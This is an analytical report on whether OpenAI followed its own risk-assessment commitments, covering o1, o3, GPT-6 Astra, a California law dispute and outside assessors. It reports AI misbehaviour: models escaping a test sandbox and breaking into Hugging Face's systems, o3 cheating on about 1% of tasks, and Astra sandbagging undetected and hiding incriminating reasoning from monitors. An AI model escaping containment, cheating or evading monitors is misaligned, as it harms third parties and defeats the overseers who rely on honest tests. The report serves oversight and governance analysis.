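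Their claim about who holds power at OpenAI is better supported, though slightly overstated. They write that leadership may bypass risk evaluations, but the sentence they cite allows leadership to decide without the advisory group and doesn't mention skipping the tests. Even so, if the chief executive did skip the tests, only the board would have the authority to intervene.

Coggins and colleagues also point to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability. The clause resembles the disclaimer in Google's policy that Johnston had criticised, but has stricter conditions. OpenAI must find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause loosens OpenAI's promises about safeguards but not about assessment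 and, if anything, requires an extra assessment before OpenAI can use it.

### The case for flexible frameworks

Defenders of flexible frameworks can reply that all three assessments ask too much of a young field. Nobody yet knows which tests best predict harm, and a company that commits to a fixed procedure may keep following it after it stops being useful. For example, OpenAI's doubling rule could have required repeated tests during a training run in which nothing important changed. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretionary wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, and cite the view that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment.

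California can now fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. A company that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that writes "as appropriate", even if the two do the same work. Critics who mark down every discretionary phrase may be penalising companies for following good legal advice as well as for weak safety practice.

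This is a reasonable defence of flexibility about methods, and of some flexibility about timing, but it doesn't justify having no minimum. OpenAI could keep a simple rule, such as a test every three months or at each doubling, and still choose its methods freely. Anthropic and Naver both put such rules in writing, though this is only modest evidence that the rules work. Anthropic has since replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, and Naver, which is not among the leading developers, may face less pressure to follow its rule.

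Outside auditors could also make a flexible framework more trustworthy. If they could check how OpenAI decides whether a training run needs an early assessment, the company could keep its discretion while giving the public some assurance that it was using that discretion well. Stelling and colleagues give credit for this kind of auditing on some criteria, even where a company's public promises are loose. In Version 2, OpenAI requires independent audits of its security for High models, but outside testing of a model's capabilities is optional. OpenAI doesn't commit to an audit of its risk assessments or of whether it follows the Framework.

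## Has OpenAI assessed risk in practice at each stage?

OpenAI tested its major models before releasing them, and it reports also testing them during training. It has done worst at judging the risks of running unfinished models inside the company. In July 2026 it disclosed that models had attacked another business during testing. It publishes too little for outsiders to tell what it does before training.

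### Before release: o1 and o3

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in December 2024. In the system card, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had tested for dangerous capabilities throughout training, with a final round of tests before launch. But the results it published came from a "near-final, post-mitigation model", a late version that had been through safety training but wasn't identical to the one customers received. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project was referring to this when he complained that OpenAI was struggling to follow its own framework.

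OpenAI said only that exact scores for the released model might vary with "final parameters, system prompt, and other factors". It didn't say how much the model had changed, or why it hadn't published results for the final version. The difference probably mattered little in cybersecurity, where o1 solved 13% of professional-level hacking exercises and OpenAI rated its risk low. For chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI rated o1's risk medium, the highest rating at which the beta allowed release, so a late gain in ability large enough to raise that rating would have barred the launch.

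In April 2025, OpenAI launched o3 and the smaller o4-mini, its first models under Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. It reported running automated tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then a final automated sweep on the "launch candidates". The Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither model reached the High threshold in any Tracked Category. The result was close in biology, where several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. Because the margin was small, it mattered that OpenAI repeated the tests on the final candidates.

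Later in 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had released the same version of their flagship model that went through the final round of safety tests. OpenAI chose "yes", but added that it had run its evaluations on an earlier checkpoint and then confirmed the automated results on the final one, so slower work, such as attacks by human experts, may have covered only the earlier version. This is still a reasonable compromise, because expert testing takes weeks and rerunning the automated tests should catch a large jump in ability. In the same survey, OpenAI described the implementation of its safety framework as "in progress" rather than choosing the option for substantially implemented.

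METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days. According to OpenAI's summary, METR warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances of safety by testing a fully trained model, and suggested that testing during development may be important. METR also found that o3 cheated in about 1% of its attempts at tasks, which raised the possibility that a model might hide what it can do.

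There is some evidence that OpenAI's reviews before release have consequences. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes his testimony but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee made the requests. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation.

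### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability when they escaped.

Not For Private Gain has assembled a timeline, partly from OpenAI's own disclosures. Models in training first gained unauthorised access to the internet about two months before the disclosure. Staff noticed unusual behaviour in May but didn't understand its significance. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After a server crashed in early July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing within days. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had reported it publicly. OpenAI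 has a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run on these tests.

So OpenAI was measuring what its models could do, which is part of any risk assessment, but it misjudged the danger of the test itself. Under Commitment I, companies should consider the contexts in which they develop and deploy a model. OpenAI later wrote that, based on retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If that is right, the models were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been in its public products, and an assessment of only the planned release would have missed the risk.

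Not For Private Gain reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

### Astra during development

OpenAI was training its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, when the attack came to light, but Astra was not involved. On 7 August, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had come to this conclusion about Astra only the night before, from tests run over the previous few days.

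OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. It also said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. This was more open than its policies had required a year earlier, when it told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written rule to notify outside authorities if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk.

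OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs and evaluations to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models could use tools. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

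The hold on the largest run is the clearest public example of OpenAI assessing risk before training. OpenAI gathered evidence from smaller experiments, set conditions, and restarted the run on 28 August once it had met them. That process should satisfy even a strict reading of Commitment I. But OpenAI adopted it only after a serious incident, and the run was further training for future versions of Astra, so it tells us little about what OpenAI does before it starts on a new model. OpenAI's August and September posts about Astra don't describe any forecast or assessment from before training began. OpenAI may have done one without publishing it, since it told the G7 reporting scheme that it starts with an initial risk assessment.

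On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material from this test had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested the model against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI completed this thorough capability assessment before release.

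OpenAI also tested its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable everywhere, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are in a test.

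According to the system card, when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests deliberately, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. Astra is also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the company's alignment tests overall suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But the findings are still troubling for risk assessment, because capability tests only work if the model performs as well as it can, and OpenAI now has a weaker way of checking that it does.

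OpenAI introduced alignment tests that Astra-based models had to pass before internal release, followed by a period of restricted access. This removes some of the doubt about whether OpenAI assesses models before deploying them internally, at least for Astra.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised its safeguards. The company had expected to update the Framework before releasing Astra, but released it on 3 September without the update. The objection is sound because a proper evaluation needs a limit fixed beforehand, and OpenAI was still working out its standard for Critical safeguards while it decided whether Astra met it. The safeguards may still be adequate, but a company under pressure to launch can more easily weaken a standard it is still writing.

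It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards. It paused some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. A defender could argue that the controls OpenAI announced on 7 August were the safeguards it had to specify, so work that met them could continue under the instruction.

### After release

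OpenAI has reassessed some models after release, though without a visible schedule. In 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it made the model too flattering. In April 2026, a year after launching o3, it added new tests to o3's system card on how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. It has also published results for Astra on newer versions of its alignment tests, and it monitors customers' use of Astra for unauthorised actions whenever the model uses tools. Commitment I doesn't say how often a company should repeat its assessments. These examples show that OpenAI's work continues after launch, but not that it covers every model.

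### The missing loss-of-control ratings

The Midas Project's September 2026 complaint concerns publication. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The law took effect in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it requires AI developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The bill's definition of such a risk, as described in a California State Assembly analysis, uses almost the same casualty and damage thresholds as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and includes harm from a model evading human control. Developers must also publish a summary of their assessments under the framework when they release a new frontier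 model.

The three risk tiers in OpenAI's framework also apply to loss of control. Since publishing the framework in May, OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 (first as a preview) and Astra. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for any of these releases. Johnston told Fortune that a company must follow its own rules, though "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It also pointed to its Preparedness Framework and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations.

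This reply works well for cybersecurity, where anyone who knows that Astra is Critical also knows it belongs in the third tier. It works badly for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for that risk, and its AI self-improvement category covers only part of it.

Even so, OpenAI did assess much of this risk. The Astra system card reports on whether the model stays within its authority, hides its abilities and evades monitoring, all of which bear on loss of control. A model belongs in the second tier if, among other things, it can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests. OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when asked to sabotage certain tasks. But OpenAI didn't say whether this was reliable enough for the second tier, so a reader can't tell whether it made that judgment at all.

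OpenAI can partly defend itself because, in the Frontier Governance Framework, it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But it also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, it could have published the result with little extra work.

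The dispute seems to have gone no further in public. OpenAI had listed six updates to the Astra system card by 29 September, but none of them added tiers. California does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty by early December.

The Midas Project had made a similar allegation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The dispute was over whether the model needed extra safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the model needed them only if it combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and OpenAI believed it lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous". In both cases OpenAI had tested the model, and the disagreement was over what OpenAI's own rules required next.

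### Outside measures

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is the more useful of two outside measures, because its risk assessment grades are based on what companies have done rather than what they promise. Seven experts graded OpenAI in this section, and their average was a C+. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also got a C+, but the institute ranked OpenAI first for its broader set of tests and its varied work with external testers.

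The experts considered six indicators, including dangerous-capability tests, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and external testing before release. None covers testing before or during training, so OpenAI could lead this section without doing either. The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack or released Astra. The institute did recommend that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than after", which is roughly what OpenAI began to do with Astra that summer.

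OpenAI did worse in Stanford University's transparency index of December 2025, which gave it zero for "pre-deployment risk evaluation". The index measures disclosure, and a company gets a point only if it publishes the particular information an indicator requires. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI got zero for its data processing methods because it said that it filters its training data rigorously but gave no substantive detail. The zero for risk evaluation is therefore a criticism of what OpenAI published, and can't mean that it did no tests, since the system card for the same models describes dozens.

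The Stanford report gave OpenAI a zero for not disclosing how much computing power it used in the final training run. Without that figure, outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI tested its models at every doubling of effective compute, even while the beta still required it to.

### The embedded assessors

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements that could let outsiders see more of this work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which build tools for inspecting how models work.

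METR and Apollo had tested OpenAI's models before, with limited access. When METR tested o1, it lacked information about how OpenAI had trained the model to use tools, and believed that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious. Apollo could not read o1's private reasoning and had to ask the model for summaries. Assessors working inside the company could in principle avoid these problems. They could also see material OpenAI doesn't publish, such as the initial risk assessment it says it makes before development, or its reasons for testing or not testing during a particular training run.

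Each assessor agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI, so a stage outside that scope may go unexamined. The assessors publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Some redaction is reasonable, because a report on a model's hacking ability or a company's security could help attackers. A delay could be more damaging if it kept the public from learning of a faulty assessment until after OpenAI had released the model.
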